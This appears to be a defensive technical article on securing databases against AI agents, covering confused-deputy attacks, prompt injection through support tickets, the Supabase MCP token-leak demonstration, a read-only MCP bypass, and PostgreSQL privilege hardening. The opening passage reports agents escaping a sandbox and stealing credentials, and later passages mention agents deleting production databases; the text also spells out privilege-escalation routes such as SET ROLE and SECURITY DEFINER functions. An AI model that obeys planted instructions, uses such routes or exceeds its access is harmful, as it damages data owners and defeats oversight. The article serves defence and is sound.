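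One agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on a Hugging Face server and obtained the machine's temporary credentials, but the cluster denied its requests for stored secrets. Agents using OpenAI's research model found other routes and obtained secrets. OpenAI says the two models are comparable in scale, so the research model's training in persistence and teamwork may explain the difference. The comparison is not controlled, though, because the research model was behind much more of the activity and so had more chances to succeed. METR's findings also suggest that teamwork mattered. The agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest.

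Ordinary weaknesses explain most of what happened at the unnamed company and in Hugging Face's datasets-server database. Any intruder who had reached the processing servers would have found the same static password. The agent's capability explains more about the escape from the sandbox and the administrator accounts in Artifactory, since OpenAI could not have fixed a flaw it didn't know existed.

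Ordinary controls still stopped these agents in several places. They failed to reach the main database, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts 84 refusals when they tried to use stores of credentials and cluster keys. But one successful read gave them the object with 136 keys, and most of what they did afterwards depended on it.

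## Can an outsider use an agent's write access?

The agents that got into Hugging Face had to find their own way to a database login. An outsider can skip that work if a company has given its agent a login with write access and the agent reads text from strangers. The outsider only has to send text that leads the agent to make the change they want. The agent uses a valid login that the company meant it to have, but the outsider has no right to change the database.

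### Hardy's compiler

This problem gets its name from Hardy's short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. The paper tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

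Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, Tymshare and the customer. The compiler should have used Tymshare's permission for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using. Restricting output to the customer's own directory would have blocked legitimate uses, and a list of protected files would have needed constant updating. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

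Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tickets that both identify an object and give access to it. A customer would hand the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name. Knowing the name of the billing file would then be useless to a customer who had no ticket for it.

A database agent is in much the same position as the compiler, since it has a login from the company and takes requests from people with fewer rights. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack formally. If R is the set of permitted (party, resource) pairs, the attack occurs when (user, target) is not in R, (agent, target) is in R, and the agent accesses the target for the user. In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent looks them up with its own rights.

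This definition covers only the user who set the task. With prompt injection, that user may be fully authorized to use the database, while the unwanted request comes from whoever wrote a document the agent reads. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also describes this case, in which injected content redirects an agent with legitimate authority towards an attacker's goal.

### Why planted text works

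A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls in one stream of text, as *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Developers can put markers between these parts, but the markers are also text, and planted text can imitate a trusted instruction.

Prompt injection may be harder to prevent than SQL injection, which also turns a visitor's text into a command. David C warns against comparing the two in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never executes it. A model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from everything before it. David C therefore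 thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and calls models "inherently confusable" deputies.

Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction outside the user's request, because agents need some of them, such as the documentation for their tools. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that, while summarising one GitLab issue, finds that the issue depends on another and usefully summarises both. They distinguish this from a harmful injection by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents often have poor information about an instruction's source and only a vague user request against which to judge the change.

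### From a support ticket to a write

Suppose a customer of the web shop sends a support ticket asking when order 1182 will arrive. The customer adds a line asking any AI assistant that reads the ticket to give the order priority. The shop has an agent that uses the `app_user` login.

1. The shop's website saves the ticket with a parameterised query. The database stores the whole message as data, just as it should.
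2. The next morning, an employee asks the agent to summarise the open tickets.
3. The model emits a tool call to read them. The harness runs it and adds the tickets to the model's context, below the employee's request.
4. The model treats the customer's extra line as part of the job and emits a second call, which sets the order's status to "priority".
5. The server confirms that `app_user` may update `purchases`, and commits the change.

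The customer never had a login, and the employee only wanted a summary. The database's log attributes the change to `app_user`. A model might well ignore the extra line or point it out to the employee, but if it followed the line instead, nothing in the database would stop the write.

Surapani and colleagues draw two graphs of such a system, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other where information came from. The shop's database belongs in both because it supplies the stranger's text and receives the command. They argue that a check on the agent's calls should use both graphs. A database server normally has information only about authority, and only for the account that logged in.

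An outsider may need fewer steps if they can talk to the agent directly. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a public chatbot that turns visitors' questions into SQL and runs them on a PostgreSQL database. In the case it discusses, the chatbot's login could access every table and run any kind of statement, so a visitor could get the chatbot to run a harmful command by asking for it in ordinary language.

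### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis staged an attack of this kind on Supabase, the PostgreSQL hosting service. The programmer Simon Willison summarised it on 6 July in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025). In his account, a developer used the code editor Cursor, which was connected to a database through Supabase's MCP server, and asked Cursor's agent to list the latest support tickets.

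The agent connected as `service_role`, an account that bypasses row-level security, the database setting that limits which rows each account can see or change. One ticket contained instructions for the agent. The agent followed them, reading the private table `integration_tokens` and inserting its contents into `support_messages` as a new message on the ticket, where the attacker could read them.

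Customers could presumably already add messages to their own tickets through the website, so being able to write to that table gained the attacker little by itself. The harm came because the agent could also read the tokens. A rule that limited the agent to reading tables and replying to tickets would have allowed the whole attack. If those tokens worked, they could also have given the attacker access to other services.

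Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Usually a developer has to connect several tools to create it, but here one MCP server supplied all three. Supabase already recommended a read-only mode, which would have blocked this attack by preventing the insert.

In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), Supabase accepted that an agent connected to a live database without further safeguards could leak data. It denied that the MCP server bypassed row-level security, which it said remained "fully enforced", but conceded that the server had operated at a higher privilege in this case. Both sides have a point, since row-level security was on but didn't constrain the account the agent used, and so didn't hinder the attacker.

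Supabase also said it knew of no reported case in which a customer had lost data this way, but victims could easily miss an attack that looks like an employee's agent answering a ticket.

The company had tried to make the attack harder by wrapping query results in a warning to the model not to follow commands inside them. It tested the warning on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it, and advised developers never to connect agents directly to production data. The post's author had at first wanted to criticise General Analysis's test setup, but then accepted that many people who build software with AI have no separate test database. Lemkin didn't have one when he lost his records on Replit that same July.

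### What has happened since

Supabase now runs a hosted MCP server, which it was only planning when it replied to the demonstration. Its documentation uses a malicious support ticket as an example of prompt injection and warns that the wrapped results are "not foolproof". Supabase recommends read-only mode and restricting the server to one project, and it includes both settings in the address that developers copy from its dashboard. But a developer who uses the address without those settings still gets a server that can write to every project in the account. In September 2025 the company said it was working on tokens with narrower permissions. Supabase tells developers who set up their own login for the hosted server to grant write access to every available scope, and says finer scopes will come "in the future".

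Newer models haven't removed the problem either. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, all through one shared flaw. More training data doesn't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. *SoK* (2026), an academic classification of these attacks, cites OWASP's 2026 list of flaws in language model applications, which still ranks prompt injection first.

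Some models resist planted instructions much better than others. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models with planted text that presented an unauthorised action as necessary for the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The presentation also mattered. Gemma 3 12B never attempted the action when the request was crude, but did so in 57.1% of trials when the request seemed to belong to the task. These trials took place in a sandbox with text designed to work, so they don't predict how often a real company would suffer an attack. However, they suggest that a company takes on more risk if it picks a cheap model to handle thousands of tickets.

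### Five ways to escalate an agent's privileges

Security researchers usually say that a program has escalated its privileges when it gets rights beyond those it was given. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) uses a wider definition for agents, under which any action outside the minimal set needed to fulfil a request is an escalation. In the terms used for the web shop, these actions make up D \ N. Giving order 1182 priority counts as an escalation under this definition, even though the agent's login allowed it.

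They identify five ways in which an attacker can bring this about:

- A malicious user gives the agent the instruction directly.
- The instruction arrives in the result of a tool call, as in the support ticket.
- An attacker plants it in a collection of documents that the agent searches for background information.
- One agent sends it to another agent that has more rights.
- A third-party agent that someone has installed takes unauthorised actions itself.

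The fourth is closest to Hardy's story. In the paper's example, a user installs a web-search agent that has hidden instructions. The search agent has no access to the front door, but it asks the household's smart-lock agent to open the door, and the smart-lock agent does. A search agent without hidden instructions could pass on the same request after reading a malicious web page.

The definition is broader than the paper's threat model, which assumes that agents escalate only when an outsider prompts them to. The PocketOS deletion doesn't fit that assumption, since no outsider was involved.

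### A defence that follows the text

Ji and colleagues built a defence called SEAgent, which tracks where an agent's information comes from. Every tool, agent and document collection has labels. A tool's labels show, for example, whether it reads or writes, how much harm it could do, and whether its results contain unchecked text from outside. While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between them. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against a set of rules and allows the call, blocks it or prompts the user.

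One SEAgent rule blocks a tool call if unchecked external text has reached the agent and the tool can write or run something of at least moderate sensitivity. With suitable labels, this would stop the change to order 1182. SEAgent wouldn't have to detect the attack, because the rule is triggered by the path from the ticket to the write. But the rule covers only sources labelled as external. If an administrator labelled the ticket database as local because the company owns it, the rule wouldn't apply to text that strangers had put there.

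The researchers compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps tools apart. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against the undefended agent, 0.82% against IsolateGPT and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. On that benchmark, instructions planted in document collections succeeded 50% to 80% of the time against the undefended agent, depending on the kind of harm, and up to 55% of the time against IsolateGPT.

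To see how much useful work the defences cost, they used a third benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 harmless tasks. The table shows the share of correct tool calls, with the share of tasks wrongly flagged as attacks in brackets:

| Tools needed | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 54.0% (5.3%) | 74.7% (0%) |
| Two | 79.3% | 37.3% (18.3%) | 71.3% (0%) |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% (5.9%) | 67.9% (5.1%) |

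SEAgent did far better than IsolateGPT and about as well as no defence. In a separate run with its memory component switched on, the average fell from 73.0% without a defence to 68.3% with SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues call modest. The drop was much larger on two-tool tasks, from 74.4% to 50.0%.

The perfect scores against attacks call for some caution. Ji and colleagues measured attacks and useful work on different tasks, and a rule that blocks every sensitive write after the agent reads outside text would also stop nearly every attack. How much useful work such a rule would block depends on how often people want an agent to read something and then act on it, which is most of what a support agent does. The researchers tested only one case of an attack through a second agent, and ran no experiment on malicious users, whom SEAgent handles by keeping each user's history separate. In a further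 test with several agents, SEAgent matched or beat the undefended system, but its blocking rules were switched off.

SEAgent wrongly flagged only two tasks, both of which involved the agent consulting Wikipedia and then trying to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would end the false alarms, but it would also let through text an attacker had added, since anyone can edit Wikipedia.

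### The limits of least privilege

Least privilege reduces what an outsider can do through an agent. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything with a tool that the agent can. If the shop's agent can only read tickets, the planted line can't affect order 1182. If it can update orders but not delete them, an attacker can introduce errors into the order list but can't empty it. These limits hold however the attack is worded.

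But the agent has to keep the rights its job requires, and an outsider can use those too. Suppose the shop wants its agent to give orders priority when an employee asks. The command is then the same whether the idea came from the employee or from the ticket:

```
UPDATE purchases SET status = 'priority' WHERE id = 1182
```

The server receives the same text from the same account in both cases. The reason for the write is in the model's context, which isn't sent to the server. An agent asked to give one order priority could still give it to the wrong order, even with a permission tailored to that task and issued only for it, if the permission covered the whole table.

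A check between the model and the database can examine the values in each call. Mellafe Zuvic examined three popular toolkits for building agents and found that by default they restrict which tools an agent can use, but don't check whether the values in a call are authorised. His own check, ScopeGate, compares those values with a list that the operator wrote and the model can't change. When planted text led a model to send a merchant's payouts to a new account, ScopeGate blocked the call because the account wasn't on the list. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and allowed all 10 harmless calls. A list works for bank accounts because a merchant knows its own in advance. The shop has no such list of orders that deserve priority, because an employee could reasonably choose any of them.

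Separating the planning from the reading helps, but an outsider can still change the data that the planned calls use. In CaMeL, which Supabase recommends considering, one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone, and a second model processes untrusted text. Ji and colleagues tested it on a homeowner's request to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The agent made exactly the calls it had planned, but text in the message replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's. In the shop, the same kind of attack could make the agent apply a legitimate update to the wrong order.

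David C favours a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. The agent reading the Supabase ticket would then have had only the customer's rights and could not have opened the table of tokens. But an agent reading tickets also couldn't do anything a customer can't, such as approve a refund. An employee, or a separate process that never receives the ticket's text, would have to make that write. Customers could still abuse the rights they have, but they could have done that without the agent.

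## How can a database refuse an agent's writes?

If the shop only wants its agent to answer questions about orders, it can give the agent a read-only login. The server then rejects an `UPDATE` even if text planted in a support ticket has caused the model to send one. How well this works depends on whether the login is truly read-only and on what else the agent can access.

### Building a read-only role

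In PostgreSQL, an administrator can set up such a login with five commands. In this example, a role called `shop_owner` owns the shop's tables and creates any new ones.

```
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN PASSWORD 'a-long-random-password';
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE orders TO agent_reader;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO agent_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO agent_reader;
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE shop_owner IN SCHEMA public
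  GRANT SELECT ON TABLES TO agent_reader;
```

`CREATE ROLE` makes a role that can log in but has no rights to the shop's tables yet. `CONNECT` lets it open a session in the `orders` database. A schema is a named group of tables inside a database, and `USAGE` lets the role look up what the schema contains but not read any rows. The `SELECT` grant lets the role read every table that exists when the administrator runs the command, but not tables added later.

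The last command fills that gap but is the easiest to get wrong. According to PostgreSQL's *ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES*, it affects only future tables created by the named role. If the administrator leaves out `FOR ROLE shop_owner`, the rule applies to tables the administrator creates, and the agent can't read the next table that `shop_owner` adds. That mistake is at least safe. A cautious administrator might omit the command altogether, because it also lets the agent read sensitive tables added later, such as one containing customers' access tokens.

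To test the role, the administrator logs in with the connection string that the agent will use and tries the familiar update:

```
UPDATE purchases SET status = 'shipped' WHERE id = 1182;
ERROR:  permission denied for table purchases
```

KBY Technologies' *SQLSTATE 42501* lists this error under the code 42501, which means the role lacks a privilege the command needs. The administrator should also try to insert a row, delete one and create a table. A test in the administrator's own session would not show what the role can do, because that session has the administrator's rights.

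### What can undo the setup

A failed update shows only that one command failed at that time. The agent's database role may have other ways to write, or may gain them later.

Ownership can also give an agent write access, since an owner needs no grant to change or drop a table. PostgreSQL extends the owner's rights to members of the owning role, so an administrator who adds `agent_reader` to `shop_owner` to fix a missing permission gives the agent control of every table in the shop. Restoring a backup can also change who owns the tables. Cheng (2026), in *PostgreSQL restores*, describes one method that keeps the original owners and grants and another that assigns a new owner and requires the administrator to grant the application's rights again. The option that discards the old owners doesn't replace every reference to an old role. An administrator hurrying to get a shop back online could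 easily grant too much, so the agent's write access is worth testing again after a restore.

Every new PostgreSQL installation starts with one superuser, usually called `postgres`, which bypasses privilege checks. In a small project, it may be the only login set up. AWS (2026) advises against connecting an agent's database tools as a superuser or as the main administrator of a hosted database, warning that these roles can also read the system tables where PostgreSQL stores credentials.

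Membership in another role can give an agent write access that the test above misses. PostgreSQL has three options for a membership: `INHERIT` lets the member use the other role's rights automatically, `SET` lets it switch to that role, and `ADMIN` lets it give the membership to others. Suppose an administrator once ran this command:

```
GRANT app_user TO agent_reader WITH INHERIT FALSE, SET TRUE;
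```

The update still fails, because `agent_reader` doesn't inherit the right to make it. But if the agent first runs `SET ROLE app_user`, the same update succeeds. An agent that has just received a "permission denied" error might well look up which roles it belongs to.

A grant to `PUBLIC` applies to every role on the server, including roles that don't exist yet. If a programmer once granted `UPDATE` on `purchases` to `PUBLIC` to get rid of an error, `agent_reader` can update that table. Revoking the right from `agent_reader` wouldn't help, because that role never had a grant of its own. PostgreSQL gives `PUBLIC` no rights on new tables, but it lets every role connect to new databases and run new functions.

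Functions are the least obvious route. A function normally runs with the rights of whoever calls it, but its creator can mark it `SECURITY DEFINER`, which makes it run with its owner's rights instead:

```
CREATE FUNCTION mark_shipped(order_id int) RETURNS void
LANGUAGE sql SECURITY DEFINER SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
AS $$ UPDATE public.purchases SET status = 'shipped'
      WHERE id = order_id $$;
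```

If `shop_owner` creates this function, `agent_reader` can run `SELECT mark_shipped(1182)` and change the order. The command begins with `SELECT`, so a filter that only looks for words like `UPDATE` would let it through. The shop may want some programs to have exactly this narrow ability, but every other role gets it too unless someone withdraws it. An administrator can stop new functions from being open to everyone with one more default:

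```
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE shop_owner
  REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTIONS FROM PUBLIC;
```

Adding `IN SCHEMA public` to this command would make it useless, because defaults for a single schema can only add rights to the global defaults. The command also does not change rights on existing functions.

The function's `search_path` setting prevents another attack by fixing the order in which PostgreSQL searches schemas for a name. baseballyama's *postgresql/no-security-definer-without-search-path*, a rule for an SQL code checker, explains that a caller who controls this order can substitute their own function for a built-in one. The substitute then runs with the owner's rights. An agent would need a schema where it can create the substitute, and `agent_reader` shouldn't have one.

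In PostgreSQL, an administrator can check whether an agent's role has permission to update a table by calling the built-in function `has_table_privilege('agent_reader', 'purchases', 'UPDATE')`. The function takes direct grants, inherited grants and grants to `PUBLIC` into account. It doesn't cover what the role could do after `SET ROLE` or through a function owned by another role, so the administrator has to check those separately.

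Hosting services may also add grants. Supabase used to give three built-in roles the right to read, insert, update and delete in every new table in the `public` schema. One of them, `anon`, represents visitors who haven't logged in. Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026) reports that the company changed this for new projects from May and set 30 October as the date for existing ones. Existing tables keep their grants, so old projects still need checking.

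### Read-only settings that the agent can change

A developer who doesn't want to create a new role can log in as `app_user` and make the session read-only. PostgreSQL then refuses to change ordinary tables. It can apply this to a single transaction, a group of commands that take effect together or not at all, or use it as the default for every transaction in a session. With the following line, an administrator makes it the default whenever `app_user` logs in:

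```
ALTER ROLE app_user SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

The role still has all its rights, however, and PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* explains that a client can override the session's read-only default for an individual transaction. *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a series of posts about PostgreSQL's settings, calls this default "a guardrail, not a sandbox". postgresqlco.nf's *default_transaction_read_only* therefore says that the option "is not really a security setting", and recommends it for avoiding accidents.

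The wording of the error shows which kind of refusal the agent has met:

| What blocks the update | Error | Can the client lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing privilege | permission denied for table purchases | No, unless it can use another role |
| Read-only session or transaction | cannot execute UPDATE in a read-only transaction | Yes, by starting a transaction that can write |
| Read-only copy of the server | cannot execute UPDATE in a read-only transaction | No, as long as the server remains a copy |

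This setting is enough for a reporting script that never changes it. But an agent writes new commands in response to errors, and it can easily work out from the second message what to change.

Anthropic's example MCP server for PostgreSQL was meant to give agents read-only access, but an agent could get around the restriction. Developers could use the server to let a chatbot answer questions about their data. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that, for each request, the server opened a read-only transaction, ran the agent's SQL, and then cancelled the transaction. But the server accepted several commands in one request, so an agent could send one command that ended the read-only transaction and another that changed or deleted data. PostgreSQL ran the second command with all the rights of the login, and the server's attempt to cancel the transaction had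 no effect because it had already ended. In Datadog's demonstration, this deleted every table.

With a login like `agent_reader`, the second command would have failed outside the transaction too. Datadog fixed the code so that it accepts only one command at a time, but still recommends a restricted login.

The fix never reached many of the people who needed it. Anthropic released the server on 19 November 2024, and a researcher reported the flaw eight days later. Datadog, unaware of that report, reported it again in April 2025. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, fixed its own version of the server within days. Anthropic repaired the source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, along with other servers it considered unready for production, but it didn't publish a repaired package. In August, the flawed package was still getting about 21,000 downloads a week from the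 main registry of JavaScript packages. Some of those downloads were probably automated, so the count doesn't show how many live databases were at risk.

AWS disclosed a similar problem in 2026. Planted text could get past the default read-only mode of AWS Labs' PostgreSQL server for MCP and run a program on the database's machine, but only if the MCP server's login was a superuser or had the special right to run programs. Forkast describes a flaw in a third product, Postgres MCP Pro, and recommends a login that can't read the database server's files. It criticises developers for treating checks in such programs "as if they were database-level security boundaries". The criticism is fair, because these programs have to work out what SQL will do before PostgreSQL runs it, while PostgreSQL checks the privilege at the moment of use.

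Read-only transactions remain useful as an extra layer, and PostgreSQL has closed one gap in them. The `postgres_fdw` extension lets a database work with tables on another server. Before version 19, a read-only transaction could still change rows there. According to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026), version 19, released on 19 November, passes the read-only status on to the other server.

### Limiting the rows an agent can change

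An agent that has to update orders can't use a read-only role, but it may not need every order. With row-level security, the table's owner can write policies that limit which ones it may change. Suppose the shop has a role `agent_writer` with the right to read and update `purchases`, and a column that marks old orders as archived:

```
ALTER TABLE purchases ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY agent_reads ON purchases FOR SELECT
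  TO agent_writer USING (true);
CREATE POLICY agent_updates ON purchases FOR UPDATE
  TO agent_writer USING (NOT archived);
```

The agent can read all orders but change only current ones. If it omits the `WHERE` clause from an update, it damages the current orders but not the years of archived ones. If it tries to update an archived order, PostgreSQL changes no rows and raises no error, so the agent's harness should check the row count before the agent reports success. The shop also needs a policy for `app_user`, because once row-level security is on, ordinary roles without a policy can't see any rows.

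PostgreSQL exempts superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute from row-level security policies. It normally exempts the table's owner too, although the owner can choose to be subject to them. The account in the Supabase demonstration was exempt.

### Giving the agent a copy

A company can also send an agent's queries to a read replica, a second server that continuously copies changes from the main one. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* describes connections to such a server as "strictly read-only", and the client can't turn this off, even to write to a temporary table. If someone mistakenly adds `agent_reader` to a group that can write, its updates on the replica still fail.

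A read-only replica leaves three gaps. It has the same roles and passwords as the primary, so an agent that can reach both servers can change the host name in its connection string and try again on the primary. If the primary fails and the replica takes over, sessions already open on the replica stay connected and can start to write. And the read-only rule covers only the replica's own data, so a function there may still be able to write to a different database. A replica works best with a read-only role.

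The replica can't replace a backup, because it soon copies any table deletion made on the primary. An agent that has just asked another program to change an order may also read the old status if the replica hasn't copied the change yet. PostgreSQL 19's new `WAIT` command lets a client wait until the replica has caught up.

### Restricting where a login works

The file of rules that PostgreSQL uses to authenticate clients can tie each role to particular addresses. These two rules apply to encrypted connections with a password:

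```
# type    database  user          address        method
hostssl   orders    app_user      10.0.1.10/32   scram-sha-256
hostssl   orders    agent_reader  10.0.5.0/24    scram-sha-256
```

The shop's web server has the address 10.0.1.10, and the shop's agents run on machines whose addresses begin with 10.0.5. If an agent finds the password of `app_user` in an old script and tries to use it, the database rejects the login because no rule lets `app_user` log in from the agent's machine. This prevents much of the harm from forgotten credentials without anyone having to find them first. A broader rule in the same file, such as one that lets every user log in from anywhere, would remove this protection.

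Companies often also put a firewall in front of the database, with its own list of approved addresses, like the one that helped keep agents out of Hugging Face's main database. But a firewall usually can't distinguish one database user from another. Neither list helps if the agent runs on an approved machine or takes one over.

### Separating production from development

Separate logins for production and development protect the production database when an agent connects to the wrong address. The agent that wiped a Supabase database in July had given Prisma the production address instead of the address of a disposable database. If an agent's only login is `dev_user`, and that role exists only on the development server, any command it accidentally sends to production fails at login.

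The two databases should also be on different servers. PostgreSQL's roles belong to a whole server, and by default every role can connect to every database on it. If a company keeps `orders` and `orders_test` on one server, `dev_user` can still connect to `orders` even if it owns only the test tables. It may then be able to use any privileges carelessly granted to `PUBLIC` there.

### When the agent also has a cloud token

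None of these controls applies to a command that goes to the hosting provider. Suppose the shop has set up `agent_reader` correctly, but a token for its whole hosting account is in the same project folder:

| Action | With the `agent_reader` login | With the hosting token |
|---|---|---|
| Mark order 1182 as shipped | Refused | Possible if the provider lets the token set a new administrator password |
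| Drop the `purchases` table | Refused | Possible in the same way |
| Delete the server's disk | Not available through SQL | Accepted |
| Delete the provider's backups | Not available through SQL | Accepted if the token covers backups |

The deletion at PocketOS bypassed the database's own permissions in this way. *AI Agent Write Safety* (Zava, 2026) concludes from this case that companies should limit credentials by operation, resource and environment, and enforce those limits outside the agent's reasoning. Otherwise, the mistake that leads the agent to issue a harmful command could also lead it to lift the limits.

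Some providers offer deletion protection, a lock that prevents a database from being deleted. It would have stopped a careless command like the one that deleted Grigorev's course platform, but an agent that gets an error may use the same token to switch the lock off. Only an account that no agent uses should be able to do that. A delay before the provider erases anything is safer, provided the caller can't shorten it. Neither measure affects SQL commands, so a role that owns a table can still drop it while deletion protection is on.

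Backups need the same separation. Both PocketOS and Grigorev lost their ordinary backups together with their databases, because in each case one command deleted both. Zava advises keeping backups outside the control of the system they protect. A company can do this with a second cloud account that collects a copy every night, using a login that can only read. No production credential can then delete the copies. If production sends the copies itself, its credential should allow it to add files but not to delete or overwrite them.

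Restoring from such a backup still loses everything written since the previous night, and because the backup contains all the company's data, it needs as much protection against unauthorized reading as the database does. A thousand wrong order statuses that nobody notices for a month are harder to repair than a deletion, because the company may have discarded the last good copy by then. Zava suggests testing all of this in staging by checking whether the agent's credentials reach production or the backups, then restoring data from an isolated copy.

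### What these controls cost

Some development work doesn't fit a read-only role. A role has to own a table to add a column to it, and an owner can also drop the table. PostgreSQL has no separate `ALTER` privilege that an administrator could grant instead. The agent can write a migration and try it on a development database that it owns, while an automated job logs in as `shop_owner` and applies the migration to production. This is slower, and someone has to read the migration first. If the agent can approve its own changes to the code that the job runs, it can drop the production tables through the job, even though its own login can't write to them.

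A read-only agent can also leak data. It can read the customers' addresses in order to count them, and then include them in an email or a web request if it has a tool for that. It may also leak tokens, as the agent in the Supabase demonstration did. PostgreSQL lets an administrator grant only some columns, so the shop could replace the grant on the whole table:

```
REVOKE SELECT ON purchases FROM agent_reader;
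GRANT SELECT (id, status) ON purchases TO agent_reader;
```

The agent can now answer questions about an order's status but not about who placed it. Each new kind of question requires another grant, which is why many teams give the agent access to all tables at the start and don't narrow it later.

Finally, an agent that can only read can still slow the database down or block other work. A badly written query that compares every order with every other order can keep a server busy for hours. An agent that reads `purchases` and leaves its transaction open makes any change to the table's structure wait, and other queries may then queue behind that change. The `statement_timeout` setting cancels commands that run too long, but a client can change it for its own session. Datadog Security Labs found that the flaw in the MCP server also let one user set the limit to a millisecond. Because requests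 shared connections, other people's queries on that connection would then fail. A restricted role didn't prevent this.

An administrator can cap the number of sessions a role may open, and the role can't raise that limit. Running an agent's queries on a replica takes most of their load off the primary. When a long query on the replica needs old versions of rows, PostgreSQL either cancels the query or, if `hot_standby_feedback` is on, makes the primary keep those versions for longer. The primary's tables can then take up more disk space, even if the agent only reads from the replica.

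## How can an agent get write access for one task only?

An agent whose job is to change orders needs more than a read-only role. The shop could leave the agent logged in as `app_user` all day, but then the agent could change any order at any time. This is standing access, which stays valid between tasks until someone revokes it. The shop could instead let the agent write only when an employee has asked for a change, only to that order, and only for a few minutes.

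### The life of one credential

Suppose an employee, Maria, asks the agent to mark order 1182 as shipped. The agent has no database password. The shop runs two programs separately from the agent: an issuer, which hands out credentials, and a gateway, which changes orders for callers with a valid token. The write then goes through six steps:

1. Request: the harness tells the issuer which agent is asking, for whom, and for what change.

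```
{"agent": "shop-agent", "on_behalf_of": "maria",
 "action": "set_status", "order": 1182,
 "status": "shipped", "minutes": 5}
```

2. Policy check: the issuer checks that it knows this agent, that Maria may change orders, and that order 1182 is ready to ship.
3. Issue: the issuer creates a signed token for this one change, valid once and for five minutes. The harness keeps the token, so the model never receives it.
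4. Write: the gateway checks the token and runs one update with its own database login. If the update would affect more than one row, the gateway cancels it.
5. Expiry: after the first use, or after five minutes, the gateway refuses the token.
6. Record: the issuer and the gateway log the request, the decision and the result under a shared number, so that an investigator can trace the change to both the agent and Maria.

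The policy check is ordinary code with fixed rules, so its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the model's text is. Surapani and colleagues treat a model's output as only an input to the authorisation decision.

However, the check works only if the request is correct. If the model fills in the order number, planted text could still change it, so it is safer for the harness to take the number from Maria's own message or from a form.

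The shop still has some standing access, because the gateway's login can update every order. But the gateway runs only one fixed command, while an agent with the same login could run any command the login allows. The gateway's password also has to be stored where the agent can't read it.

The issuer could instead create a temporary database role for each task. PostgreSQL can set an expiry time for a role's password, but it checks the time only at login. A session that is already open keeps working, so the issuer would also have to close it.

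Giving a token a short lifetime does little to prevent an agent's own mistakes. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a five-minute token with the same scope would still have allowed it. Expiry mainly protects against someone who later finds the token in a log or an old script.

### Five levels of narrowing

A developer can restrict an agent's access at several levels. Surapani and colleagues discuss limits on tools, operations, arguments, data and the authority that one agent passes to another. In the shop, these could be:

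| Level | Wide access | Access for Maria's task |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `run_sql` | A tool that only sets an order's status |
| Call | Any number of changes | One change within five minutes |
| Argument | Any order and any status | Order 1182 and "shipped" |
| Data | Every table and ticket | The row for order 1182 |
| Delegation | Helper agents get the same token | Helper agents get fewer rights or none |

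Restricting an agent's tools is the easiest method, and a developer can do it separately for each step of a task. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend that an agent first write a plan and then receive only the tool for the current step. If the plan is to add up some costs and email the total, the agent has no email tool while it does the sum, so text it reads during that step can't make it send an email.

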